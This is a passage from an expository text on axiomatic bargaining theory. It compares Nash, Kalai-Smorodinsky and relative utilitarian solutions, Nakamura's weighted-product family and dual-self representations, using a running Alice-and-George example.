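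Both proofs therefore depend on choosing (t, t) from a set that also contains (1, t) and (t, 1). Someone who refuses to give up a gain just to keep the shares equal will reject the second step. Peitler gives a starker example with only three feasible points, (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Strong symmetry requires choosing (0, 0), so each player gives up at least 0.9 to avoid a difference of 0.1.

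When the list of agreements is finite, as here, the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point may contain no feasible outcome except disagreement. *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* covers problems where the feasible set can be finite, and characterizes a version of the rule using continuity, symmetry, scale invariance, a weakened independence axiom and a form of monotonicity.

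Another approach is to choose, among Pareto optimal agreements only, those whose smallest share is largest. *Nonconvex n-person bargaining* (2003) calls such rules efficient maxmin solutions and derives them from Pareto optimality, limited forms of symmetry and scale invariance, and a monotonicity axiom. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, use this version to choose engineering designs, because the line may miss every Pareto optimal design. It also works when the list of designs is finite.

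These repairs remove the waste, but they can leave several answers. In our example, the efficient maxmin solution and leximin both give (1, x) and (x, 1), and Alice and George disagree about which is better. Nagahisa and Tanaka (2000), in *ナッシュ交渉問題におけるImai解の公理化*, treat the remaining choice as a source of uncertainty for the players and assume that players cautiously consider the worst result they might get. Their safety axiom expresses part of this caution. Leximin is the only solution that satisfies safety, scale invariance, symmetry, independence, Pareto optimality and a consistency condition like Lensberg's.

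### Preferring a coin toss to both of its results

Without lotteries, Nash's rule selected both (1, x) and (x, 1). If Alice and George can use lotteries again, it selects only an even lottery between the two. If we interpret the rule's selections as all the outcomes an arbitrator likes best, she strictly prefers this lottery to either of its results, which is impossible if she maximizes expected utility.

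Peitler turns this objection into two axioms for rules that may select more than one agreement:

- No benefit of randomization: if the rule selects an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, that agreement must still be among its choices when they become available.
- Convexity: if the rule selects two agreements from a convex set, it must also select every mixture of them.

Nash's rule violates the first axiom in our example. The line rule does too, although its original choice of (x, x) was wasteful and any Pareto optimal rule would choose something else once the coin toss became available. Leximin avoids that waste but violates the axiom in the same way as Nash's rule. All three rules satisfy the convexity axiom because they select only one agreement from a convex set.

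Peitler proves that the relative utilitarian solution, which maximizes the sum of the players' shares, is the only rule that satisfies both axioms together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, ordinary symmetry and weak independence. For two players, the proof goes as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, x) and (x, 1), where x is between 0 and 1. By Pareto optimality and symmetry, the rule must select both (1, x) and (x, 1).
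2. Allow lotteries. By the first axiom, the rule still selects these two points, and by convexity it selects every mixture of them. These are all the Pareto optimal points, so it selects nothing else. At each of them, the shares add up to 1 + x, the largest possible sum.
3. Take any other feasible set, measured in shares, and choose x so that the largest sum of shares in it is 1 + x. This set fits inside the one from the second step and has the same ideal point. By weak independence, the rule must select exactly those agreements in it whose shares add up to 1 + x.
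4. By scale invariance, the same agreements are selected in the original units.

In Alice and George's original problem, option B has the largest sum of shares, about 1.095, so x is about 0.095. Option B is the only feasible agreement on the segment from (1, 0.095) to (0.095, 1), so the arbitrator chooses B outright, whereas Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both mix B with C.

Nash's rule satisfies every axiom in the theorem except no benefit of randomization, so the case against it depends on that axiom. The axiom relates a problem with lotteries to one without them and does not restrict solutions on convex sets alone, so someone who thinks bargainers can always use lotteries may see no reason to accept it. Peitler would reply that a group that chooses rationally should not find a lottery better than all of its possible results, even if lotteries are always available.

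### Whether fair chances matter

The best-known objection to this view comes from the economist Peter Diamond, who argued in 1967 that fair chances matter in themselves. If Alice and George have equal claims to an indivisible item, a fair-minded arbitrator might prefer to toss a coin even if she is indifferent about who gets the item.

Peitler accepts that the arbitrator may toss a coin to break a tie, but denies that the toss is strictly better than assigning the item outright. The relative utilitarian solution selects both ways of assigning the item, and all lotteries between them, and provides no rule for choosing among these. For him, fairness means equal consideration, which need not mean equal expected gains. He cites the American Arbitration Association's figure that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak support, since one side may have had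 the better case in many of those disputes.

The two views lead to different decisions once the tie is broken. Suppose giving the item to Alice also gives George a share of 0.01, while giving it to George gives Alice nothing. The shares sum to 1.01 if Alice gets the item and to 1 if George does, so the relative utilitarian solution always gives it to Alice. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still choose something close to an even lottery. Someone who cares about fair chances will find it hard to accept that George should lose all chance of the item because of a difference of 0.01.

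Peitler's main answer is a test in which the fair procedure risks destroying the item. Alice and George care only about who gets the item, not about the procedure. The arbitrator is unbiased and doesn't know who they are. She can give the item to one of them directly, or use a device that destroys it with probability c and otherwise gives each of them an even chance of getting it. The question is how large a c she should accept.

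Under Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, she should accept any risk below certainty. If c is 0.9, each player has only a 5% chance of getting the item, but both rules still choose the device because giving the item away directly leaves one player with nothing. Under the relative utilitarian solution, she should accept no risk, because only one person can have the item with or without a lottery.

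This is a strong objection to using either rule to measure the value of fair chances. It is less effective against Diamond, who could hold that a fair chance has some value without holding that it justifies almost any risk of destroying the item. An arbitrator who would accept a 1% risk but not a 90% risk disagrees with all three rules. To show that she is mistaken, Peitler would have to show that even 1% is too much, and his test relies on our intuitions for that.

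## Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky as two ends of one family

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both score an agreement by a weighted product of the players' shares, so both give the lowest possible score to an agreement that leaves one player with nothing. They differ only in the weights that the arbitrator considers.

### Weighted products of shares

Let sᵢ be player i's share and wᵢ that player's weight. The weighted product of the shares is s₁^(w₁) × s₂^(w₂) × … × sₙ^(wₙ). If every share is 0.6, the weighted product is also 0.6, whatever the weights. Otherwise it lies between the smallest and the largest share, and it moves towards a player's share as that player's weight grows. A weighted Nash solution maximizes this product for one fixed list of weights. The solution with powers of 0.4 and 0.6, which gave Alice and George (14, 42), is an example.

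Now suppose the arbitrator doesn't want to commit to one list. Let W be the set of lists she is willing to consider. She scores each agreement by its lowest weighted product over the lists in W and picks the agreement with the highest score.

If W contains only the list of equal weights, the score is the n-th root of the product of the shares. Each share is a gain divided by a constant, so maximizing the score also maximizes the product of the gains, which is Nash's rule. If W contains every possible list of weights, the weighted product is lowest when all the weight is on the player with the smallest share. The score is then that share, and the rule is the maxmin version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

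Between these extremes, the ideal point affects the choice whenever W contains more than one list. Recording George's gains in a larger unit shrinks every weighted product of gains, but more so under lists that give George more weight, so it can change which list produces the lowest product. With a single list, as in Nash's rule, all the products shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same, so the rule doesn't need the ideal point.

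### From one rule to the other

With two players, suppose W contains every list that gives each player a weight of at least e, where e is between 0 and 1/2. The weighted product is lowest when the player with the smaller share has as much weight as possible, namely 1 − e. The score is therefore

(smaller share)^(1−e) × (larger share)^e.

Setting e = 0 gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and e = 1/2 gives Nash's.

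At the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement for Alice and George, both shares are 7/13. A slight move towards option B lowers George's share by 6/7 of a percentage point for each point it adds to Alice's. Alice then has the larger share, so her weight is e and George's is 1 − e. The move raises the score only if e is greater than (6/7)(1 − e), which simplifies to e > 6/13, or about 0.46. A move towards option C lowers the score for every e, because Alice then has the smaller share and at least half the weight, and she loses more than George gains. Because the feasible set is convex, if no small move raises the score, no larger move does either.

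So the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement is best for every e up to 6/13, which is 92% of the range. Above 6/13, the best agreement gives Alice 35e and George 70(1 − e), so it moves from (16.2, 37.7) to Nash's (17.5, 35) as e rises to 1/2.

The intermediate rules also react differently to the regulation that stops George from gaining more than 40:

| Smallest allowed weight e | Original agreement | Agreement under the regulation | George's loss |
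|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | (16.2, 37.7) | (20.8, 27.7) | 10 |
| 0.4 | (16.2, 37.7) | (20, 30) | 7.7 |
| 0.48 | (16.8, 36.4) | (18.2, 33.6) | 2.8 |
| 0.5 (Nash) | (17.5, 35) | (17.5, 35) | 0 |

An arbitrator who dislikes George's $10 loss can reduce it by raising e, but every rule with e above 0 violates individual monotonicity in some problem. This follows from Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem, since all these rules are Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant for two players and convex sets. In their 1975 example, player 2 ends up with less in the larger set whenever e is above 1/4. Nash's theorem similarly implies that every rule with e below 1/2 violates independence of irrelevant alternatives in some problem. The intermediate rules therefore satisfy neither of the disputed axioms, although their violations can be milder.

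### The least favourable weights

In any one problem, the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement is a weighted Nash solution. If Alice's weight is w and George's is 1 − w, the weighted product of their gains on the edge from B to C is largest at (35w, 70(1 − w)). Weights of 6/13 for Alice and 7/13 for George give the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, (16.2, 37.7).

These weights are the least favourable in the sense that they minimise the highest weighted product any feasible agreement can reach. Equal shares of 7/13 produce a weighted product of 7/13, or about 0.538, under any weights, so the highest product can never be lower. The highest product equals 7/13 under weights of 6/13 and 7/13, is about 0.540 under equal weights, and rises to 1 as either player's weight approaches 1.

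If W does not contain the list (6/13, 7/13), the rule uses the closest list that W does contain. With e = 0.48, for example, Alice's weight is 0.48. The least favourable weights also change with the problem. Under the regulation, they are 9/13 for Alice and 4/13 for George, which is why the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule takes $10 from him. These weights reflect only the rate at which one player's share trades against the other's. Economists interpret fixed powers as bargaining strength, but that interpretation would be wrong for these weights.

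The arbitrator could also use W without taking a minimum. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) includes, as one of its examples, a rule under which an agreement beats another only if its weighted product is higher under every list in W. The rule selects every agreement that no other agreement beats. With e = 0.4, it selects every agreement on the edge from (14, 42) to option B, whereas taking the minimum selects only the agreement with equal shares.

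This version doesn't need the ideal point, because each comparison applies the same list to both agreements and the units cancel. Under the regulation, it still selects every previously selected agreement that remains feasible, from (15, 40) to option B. But it often selects more than one agreement, and if W contains every list, it selects every agreement that cannot be improved for both players at once. The family needs the ideal point because the minimum compares products across different lists, and that comparison also lets it select a single agreement.

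Nash's rule is the simpler of the two when the building block is the weighted product, because it then needs only one list. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation*, starts instead from the smallest weighted gain, using weights that need not add up to 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then needs only one pair of weights, 1/30 for Alice and 1/70 for George, whereas Nash's rule needs a whole curve of pairs with the same product. For each agreement, the arbitrator picks the pair on the curve most favourable to it. If the product is 1, the best pair for Nash's agreement is about 1.41 and 0.71, which makes both weighted gains about 24.7, the square root of 612.5.

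### Unknown probabilities

The idea of taking the worst case over a set comes from decision theory. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, published 1989) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

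No single probability can explain this. If you would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B, you must think black has a chance below 1/2 in urn B. By the same reasoning, you must think red has a chance below 1/2 there too, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, a person considers a set of probabilities and scores each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. Suppose you think the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst-case chance of winning is then 0.4 for either bet on urn B and 0.5 for either bet on urn A.

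Logarithms turn the bargaining rule into the same formula. The logarithm of a weighted product is w₁ log s₁ + w₂ log s₂ + … + wₙ log sₙ, and taking logarithms doesn't change which agreement has the highest score. The two theories correspond as follows:

| Bargaining | Choice under uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Player | Possible state of the world |
| Player's weight | Probability of the state |
| Logarithm of the player's share | Utility in the state |
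| Set W of weights | Set of probabilities |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | Every probability is possible |
| Nash's rule | All states are equally likely |

Two axioms are central to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. Certainty-independence requires that your preference between two bets stay the same when you mix both, in the same proportion, with a prize that doesn't depend on the state. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third bet. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good bets be at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's example, if you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B, your chance of winning is exactly 1/2, whatever the urn contains.

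Someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance faces this kind of uncertainty about which player she will be. If she thinks each player is equally likely and values a share by its logarithm, she chooses Nash's agreement. If she regards every probability as possible, she chooses the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement.

But the logarithm matters only at Nash's end. Any increasing measure of value leaves the smallest share the smallest, so if we used the shares themselves instead of their logarithms, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would stay at its end and the relative utilitarian solution would replace Nash's at the other. For two players, this gives a second family, with the score (1 − e) × (smaller share) + e × (larger share). For Alice and George, it also selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement for every e below 6/13, then switches to option B. To pair the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule with Nash's rather than with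 the relative utilitarian solution, we need a reason to multiply shares instead of adding them.

### Nakamura's theorem

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, gives a reason of this kind. His feasible sets are comprehensive but need not be convex, and his rules may select several agreements. He proves that a rule maximizes the lowest weighted product of shares over some non-empty, closed and convex set W exactly when it satisfies seven axioms:

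- Intermediate Pareto: no feasible agreement is better for every player than a selected one, and at least one selected agreement is Pareto optimal.
- Scale invariance.
- Anonymity, which is another name for ordinary symmetry.
- Continuity: if a sequence of problems approaches a limit, and agreements selected from them also approach a limit, the rule selects the limiting agreement from the limiting problem.
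- Weak independence, applied when all players have the same largest possible gain in the original problem and also in the reduced one.
- Independence of timing.
- Combination improvement.

Because of scale invariance, this form of weak independence covers any removal that shrinks everyone's largest possible gain by the same proportion, so it applies even when the ideal point drops from (30, 70) to (24, 56).

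W must be symmetric, meaning that if it contains a list of weights, it also contains every rearrangement of that list. Nakamura's statement of the theorem leaves this condition out, but anonymity requires it and his proof establishes it. If W contained only (0.6, 0.4), the rule would favour the first player even in symmetric problems. For two players, the only symmetric, closed and convex sets are those defined by a smallest allowed weight e, so the rules we tried on Alice and George are the whole family.

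The family is more varied with three players. If W contains all rearrangements of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and their mixtures, the score is the smallest share to the power 1/2, times the middle share to the power 1/3, times the largest share to the power 1/6. In Clara's problem, this rule selects (1/2, 1/2, 1) and doesn't waste her money, because every player always has some weight. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky end, her surplus may not count, which the axiom of intermediate Pareto is weak enough to permit.

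The relative utilitarian solution satisfies the first five axioms, so the argument for multiplying must come from the last two. Nakamura introduces these two axioms in a model where the players choose a production technology. A linear technology multiplies what each player has by a fixed number, which can differ between players. If the players use it for two periods, each multiplier is squared.

Independence of timing requires the players to choose the same technology whether they will use it for one period or for many. Suppose the available multipliers are (1, 0.3), (0.3, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). For one period, the relative utilitarian solution selects (0.7, 0.7), whose shares add up to 1.4. For two periods, it switches to the unequal technologies, because (0.7, 0.7) leaves (0.49, 0.49), while (1, 0.3) leaves (1, 0.09), which has a larger sum.

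This is awkward for players who can reconsider after the first period. They would then face the original choice again with different starting amounts, and by scale invariance they would choose the equal technology a second time. So the rule recommends one plan at the start and another if the players decide period by period. I find independence of timing persuasive in this setting.

Combination improvement applies when a rule selects two technologies for a single period. If the players instead have two periods and may switch, the rule must also select using one technology and then the other, or something at least as good for everyone. With only (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1) available, switching leaves both players with 0.3, while using the first technology twice leaves them with 1 and 0.09. Nakamura presents the requirement as a fairness axiom, since switching gives a more moderate distribution. Nash's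 rule only just satisfies it, because the product of the players' payoffs is 0.09 either way. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule ranks switching strictly higher.

For two players, we can prove that the axioms lead to the family without using logarithms:

1. The first five axioms provide a score for every pair of shares. Equal shares of t score t, and multiplying both shares by a number multiplies the score by that number. (Nakamura proves this separately.)
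2. Let r be the smaller share divided by the larger. The score is then the larger share times the score of (1, r). By anonymity, it doesn't matter which player has the larger share.
3. Suppose (1, r) scores v, so that it ties with (v, v). By independence of timing, the two still tie after m periods, so (1, r^m) scores v^m. Together with continuity, this means that the score of (1, r) is r^c for some constant c.
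4. The score is therefore (smaller share)^c × (larger share)^(1−c). Neither power can be negative, because the score must not fall when a share rises.
5. Take a problem in which the rule selects both (1, r) and (r, 1), with r below 1. By combination improvement, switching between them must score at least as much as staying with one. Switching gives (r, r), which scores r, and staying gives (1, r²), which scores r^(2c). So c is at least 1/2, and 1 − c is our e.

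Without combination improvement, c could be below 1/2, in which case the larger share would get more weight than the smaller one. The dual-self representation allows this by adding a step that maximizes over several sets W.

For more than two players, Nakamura uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument. After we take logarithms, the players' utilities scale up when they use a technology for longer, and shift by a constant when all shares are multiplied by the same number. A rule that is unaffected by both changes satisfies the equivalent of certainty-independence. Combination improvement becomes uncertainty aversion, because multiplying two technologies adds their logarithms.

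### When nothing compounds

Alice and George divide money once, so squaring their shares has no obvious meaning, but we could interpret it as a change in how we measure utility. If an arbitrator doesn't know whether to record gains or their square roots, independence of timing ensures that she picks the same option either way, as long as she treats both players alike. This property is attractive when the players have only a fixed list of options and no lotteries, because nothing then determines how curved their utilities should be.

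Independence of timing is harder to accept when the players can use lotteries. Suppose their shares can add up to at most 1. Every rule in the family gives each player 1/2, and the axiom then requires shares of 1/4 each after two periods. But the players could instead toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). This gives each an expected share of 1/2 however long they use the result, so following the axiom would leave both worse off.

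Combination improvement has a similar limitation. When Alice and George alternate between two options, they get the ordinary average of the two results rather than the product of their multipliers. A natural version of the axiom for them would require that alternating between two equally good agreements never be worse than keeping one. The relative utilitarian solution satisfies this version, so the modified axiom gives no reason to multiply shares instead of adding them. Nakamura's theorem is therefore strongest for decisions whose effects compound, such as a choice between investment plans.

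### Proposals that both players must accept

Multiplication is also used in probability. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, consider a mediator who can propose an agreement but not impose it. The mediator wants to maximize the probability that both players accept.

She assumes that each player is certain to refuse the disagreement outcome and certain to accept their best available agreement. For any other proposal, she looks for a lottery between these two outcomes that she thinks the player is just as likely to accept. If she also knows the player's preferences over lotteries and ranks proposals accordingly, the probability of acceptance equals the player's share. For example, if Alice's private minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30, she would accept a gain of 15 with probability 1/2.

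If the two decisions are independent, the probability that both players accept is the product of their shares, so the mediator should propose Nash's agreement. Now suppose the decisions are perfectly correlated, because both players refuse any share below the same unknown threshold. Both accept exactly when the smaller share reaches the threshold, so the probability is the smaller share, and the mediator should propose the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement. (If the decisions are as negatively correlated as possible, Bastianello and LiCalzi obtain the relative utilitarian solution.)

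| Proposal | Both accept, if independent | Both accept, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 29.0% | 53.8% |
| Nash | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Option B | 28.6% | 42.9% |

A mediator who wrongly assumes perfect correlation loses about 0.2 percentage points here, while one who wrongly assumes independence loses almost 4. If she doesn't know how the decisions are related, this favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky proposal, at least for Alice and George.

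Partial correlation produces the intermediate rules. Suppose each player's share must clear both a private threshold and a common one. A share s clears the common threshold with probability s^θ and the private one with probability s^(1−θ), where θ is between 0 and 1 and all the thresholds are independent, so each player still accepts with probability s. Both accept with probability (smaller share) × (larger share)^(1−θ), which ranks proposals the same way as the family's score with e = (1 − θ)/(2 − θ). The Kalai-Smorodinsky proposal is the best one for Alice and George once θ reaches 1/7, which is only a modest common influence on their decisions.

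This also changes how the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is cautious. As a minimum over weights, it uses the least favourable assumption about which player should count. But the probability that both players accept can't exceed the probability that the less willing one accepts, so a mediator who uses the smaller share as the probability of agreement assumes the most favourable correlation possible between their decisions.

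Bastianello and LiCalzi warn that, except in special cases, their approach cannot produce the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it uses the same ranking of proposals for every problem. The mediator must therefore revise the acceptance probabilities whenever the ideal point changes. When the regulation limits George's gain to 40, the probability that he accepts 37.7 must rise from 54% to 94%.

Some revision of George's demands is reasonable, since he will presumably accept 40 once he knows he cannot get more. But if he had privately decided to hold out for at least 39, the regulation gives him no clear reason to settle for less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky proposal follows only if his demands shrink in proportion to his best prospect. Nash's proposal is the same whether his demands shrink in proportion or not at all.

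## The dual-self representation

Every rule between Kalai-Smorodinsky's and Nash's has the arbitrator fix one set of lists of weights and score each agreement by the list in that set that gives it the lowest score. In a dual-self rule, an optimistic self first chooses which set to use, and a pessimistic self then picks the worst list in it.

### Optimism and Pessimism

The idea comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty, where Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule takes the worst case over a single set of beliefs. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, let the person have several sets. For each bet, a self they call Optimism chooses one of the sets, and a self they call Pessimism then chooses a belief from it. The score of a bet f is

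max over P in 𝒫, min over μ in P, of E_μ[u(f)],

where μ is a belief (a probability for each state of the world), P is a set of beliefs, 𝒫 is the collection of sets, and E_μ[u(f)] is the bet's expected utility under μ. They call this dual-self expected utility. If 𝒫 contains only one set, Optimism has no choice and we are back to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If every set contains only one belief, Pessimism has no choice and each bet gets its best-case score.

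Take Ellsberg's urn B again, with the chance of black anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The score depends on how we divide these beliefs into sets:

| Chance of black in each set | Score of a bet on either colour |
|---|---|
| One set: 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Two sets: 0.4 to 0.55, and 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Two sets: 0.4 to 0.45, and 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.55 |

In the second row, Optimism chooses the set from 0.45 to 0.6 for a bet on black, and Pessimism then picks 0.45 from that set. In the last row, the two sets have no belief in common, and the person prefers either bet on urn B to an even chance. The more the sets overlap, the more power Pessimism has.

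Chandrasekher and colleagues wanted a theory that allows both aversion to unknown odds and a preference for them, because experiments find both in the same people. Suppose an urn holds balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions. Most subjects prefer a 50% chance of $10 to a bet on five of the colours, but many prefer a bet on a single colour to a 10% chance of $10. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule cannot explain the second preference if the subject is indifferent between bets on the ten colours. Every belief in her set would have to give each colour a chance above 10%, and the ten chances would then add up to more than 100%.

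A dual-self rule can explain why a person prefers a bet on one colour to a 10% chance of winning, but prefers a 50% chance to a bet on five colours. Suppose every mix of colours is possible, and the person averages two beliefs, with 20% of the weight on one that Optimism chooses and 80% on one that Pessimism chooses. Both bets then score 0.2, because each wins for certain under Optimism's belief and never under Pessimism's. That score is higher than the 0.1 for a 10% chance and lower than the 0.5 for a 50% chance.

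Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that dual-self expected utility describes exactly the preferences that satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion. To build the sets from the preferences, they take, for each bet, all the beliefs under which its expected utility is at least its score. Optimism can guarantee the score by choosing this set, and the remaining axioms ensure that no set built from another bet guarantees more for the original bet.

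### Experts and an optimistic planner

Nakamura carries this structure over to bargaining, with weights on players in place of beliefs about states. His main theorem uses five of the axioms we met in the last section: intermediate Pareto, scale invariance, anonymity, continuity and weak independence. A rule satisfies them exactly when it chooses the agreements with the highest value of

max over c in C, min over w, of c(w) × s₁^(w₁) × s₂^(w₂) × … × sₙ^(wₙ).

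Here sᵢ is player i's share, w ranges over every possible list of weights, and c is a function that assigns a positive number or infinity to each list. C is a non-empty collection of such functions. It must be symmetric, meaning that rearranging the players in any of its functions gives a function in C. The logarithm of each c must be convex wherever c is finite. Finally, the highest of the functions' lowest values must be 1, which ensures that giving every player a share of t produces a score of t.

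Nakamura interprets the formula as the procedure of a planner who consults several experts, one for each c:

1. Each expert converts the players' gains into shares.
2. For each list of weights, the expert calculates the weighted product of the shares and multiplies it by c(w).
3. Because the experts dislike inequality, each reports the lowest of these numbers.
4. The planner is optimistic and takes the highest report as the agreement's score.

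A small c(w) means that the expert finds the list w reasonable, because it makes the minimum more likely to fall at w. An infinite c(w) rules w out. Nakamura calls c(w) the expert's confidence in w, although a higher value means less confidence. With a single expert, we get Nash's rule if c is 1 for equal weights and infinite for every other list, and the maxmin version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule if c is 1 for every list.

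An expert can also favour some lists without ruling out the rest. Suppose there are two players and the only expert uses c(w) = e^((w − 1/2)²), where w is Alice's weight. Then c(w) is 1 at equal weights and rises to about 1.28 when one player has all the weight. Let d be the logarithm of the larger share divided by the smaller. If d is at most 1, meaning the larger share is at most about 2.7 times the smaller, the score is √(s₁s₂) × e^(−d²/4), which is Nash's score reduced by a penalty for inequality. If the shares are further apart, the score is about 1.28 times the smaller one. So the rule resembles Nash's when the shares are close together and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule when they are far apart. For Alice and George it selects about (16.6, 36.8), which lies between the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, (16.2, 37.7), and Nash's, (17.5, 35).

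### The exact form of weak independence

Nakamura's version of weak independence applies to two problems S and S′ if S′ is part of S and, within each problem, all players have the same largest possible gain. If S′ contains at least one agreement that the rule chose from S, the rule must choose from S′ all such agreements and no others.

The basic version, as Peitler states it, imposes the same requirement whenever S and S′ have the same ideal point, even if the players' largest gains differ from each other. Only the basic version covers a removal that leaves the ideal point at (30, 70), and only Nakamura's covers one that moves it from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). With scale invariance, as we saw, Nakamura's version covers both removals.

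The extra coverage excludes, for example, a rule that picks the agreement with the smallest sum of squared shortfalls from a full share. Suppose two players cannot use lotteries and can choose (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.45, 0.2) or (0.3, 0.3), or throw away gains from any of these. The rule picks (0.45, 0.2), with a total of about 0.94 against 0.98 for (0.3, 0.3). Removing every agreement that gives either player more than 0.5 halves each player's largest possible gain, so (0.45, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3) now give shares of (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6). Their totals are now 0.37 and 0.32, so the rule picks (0.3, 0.3) instead.

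This rule satisfies the basic version, which does not apply here because the ideal point has moved. Nakamura's version rules out the switch. Under it, halving all shares cannot reverse the ranking of two agreements, a property his proof depends on.

Nakamura weakens Nash's axiom because removing agreements can shift the balance of bargaining power, and the outcome should be allowed to change with it. If the removal halves both players' largest possible gains, neither player gets an advantage, so the choice should stay the same. But largest possible gains are a crude measure of power. We could remove almost every agreement that George likes except his best one, and weak independence would still apply.

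### The proof by logarithms

The proof starts from a result in Nakamura (2025), *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*. The five axioms hold exactly when the rule maximizes some continuous score V of the players' shares that treats all players alike, rises when every share rises, and doubles when every share doubles.

We can find this score by applying the rule to a small set of agreements. For shares of (0.9, 0.4), the set contains that agreement, its mirror image (0.4, 0.9), equal shares (t, t), and anything worse than these. The mirror image makes the two players' largest gains equal, so weak independence applies. The score is the lowest t at which equal shares are among the rule's selections. It is 0.6 under Nash's rule and 0.4 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

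The rest of the proof turns this score into the formula:

1. Take logarithms and treat the players as states of the world, as in the last section. Because doubling every share doubles the score, the log score behaves like the value of a bet that rises by exactly one unit when we add one unit of utility in every state.
2. Chandrasekher and colleagues have a second theorem for preferences of this kind, in which Optimism chooses a cost function φ instead of a set of beliefs. It shows that the log score must equal the max over φ, min over w, of w₁ log s₁ + … + wₙ log sₙ + φ(w). The cost φ(w) discourages Pessimism from using the list w.
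3. Undo the logarithms. The weighted sum becomes a weighted product, and each φ(w) becomes a multiplier c(w) = e^φ(w).
4. A share of zero has no logarithm, but V is continuous, so the formula extends to such agreements.

The theorem changes if we add independence of timing, which requires the choice to stay the same when every share is squared or raised to any other whole power. The expert with c(w) = e^((w − 1/2)²) violates this requirement. It gives (0.9, 0.4) a score of about 0.509 and (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.5, so it prefers (0.9, 0.4). Squaring the shares gives (0.81, 0.16) and (0.25, 0.25), which score about 0.205 and 0.25, so the preference reverses.

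In logarithms, squaring the shares doubles every utility. Independence of timing therefore makes the log score double too, and the cost functions disappear because they would not double. Nakamura can then use the original theorem on dual-self expected utility instead of the one with costs. Each c takes only the values 1 and infinity, so an expert is a set W of acceptable lists, and the score is the maximum over the sets W of the minimum over w in W of the weighted product. If we add combination improvement, only one set remains, which gives the family from the last section.

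### When the planner has a choice

To see the optimistic step at work, compare shares of (0.9, 0.4) with equal shares of (0.6, 0.6):

| Experts | Score of (0.9, 0.4) | Score of (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One, who considers every list (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One, who considers all lists from (1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 1/3) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| One, who considers only equal weights (Nash) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
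| Two, one with (1/3, 2/3) and one with (2/3, 1/3) | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The second and fourth rows use the same two extreme lists. The expert in the second row uses whichever list is worse for the agreement, so most of the weight goes to the player with 0.4. The planner in the fourth row uses whichever is better, which gives most of the weight to the player with 0.9, and only this planner prefers the unequal agreement.

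Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule each need only one expert, so the planner's optimism has no effect on either. Nash's expert has only one list, so pessimism also has no effect on Nash's rule. The Kalai-Smorodinsky expert considers every list and reports the worst, which makes that rule the purely pessimistic case. The dual-self reading therefore describes the whole family much better than it describes the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

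Optimism does appear in the relative utilitarian solution, which satisfies all five axioms of the main theorem. With two players, we need one expert for each possible weight w for Alice. Each expert uses only its own weight and multiplies the weighted product by 1/(2w^w(1 − w)^(1−w)). For shares of (0.9, 0.4), the expert with w = 9/13 gives the highest report. The weighted product is about 0.70 and the multiplier about 0.93, so the score is 0.65, which is the average of the two shares. The highest report is always this average, so maximizing it means maximizing the sum of shares. This rule is purely optimistic because no expert has a choice of lists.

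The planner with two experts also favours inequality in Alice and George's original problem. She chooses option B, with shares of 0.67 and 0.43 and a score of about 0.575, over the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, which scores 0.538. If two players can divide a dollar and each values money in proportion to its amount, she rejects the equal split and gives two thirds to one player and one third to the other. Either player may get the larger share.

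With two players and independence of timing, we never need both selves. The score is the same as in the last section, except that e, the power on the larger share, can now exceed 1/2. When e is at most 1/2, one cautious expert is enough. When e is larger, we can give every expert a single list and leave the whole choice to the planner.

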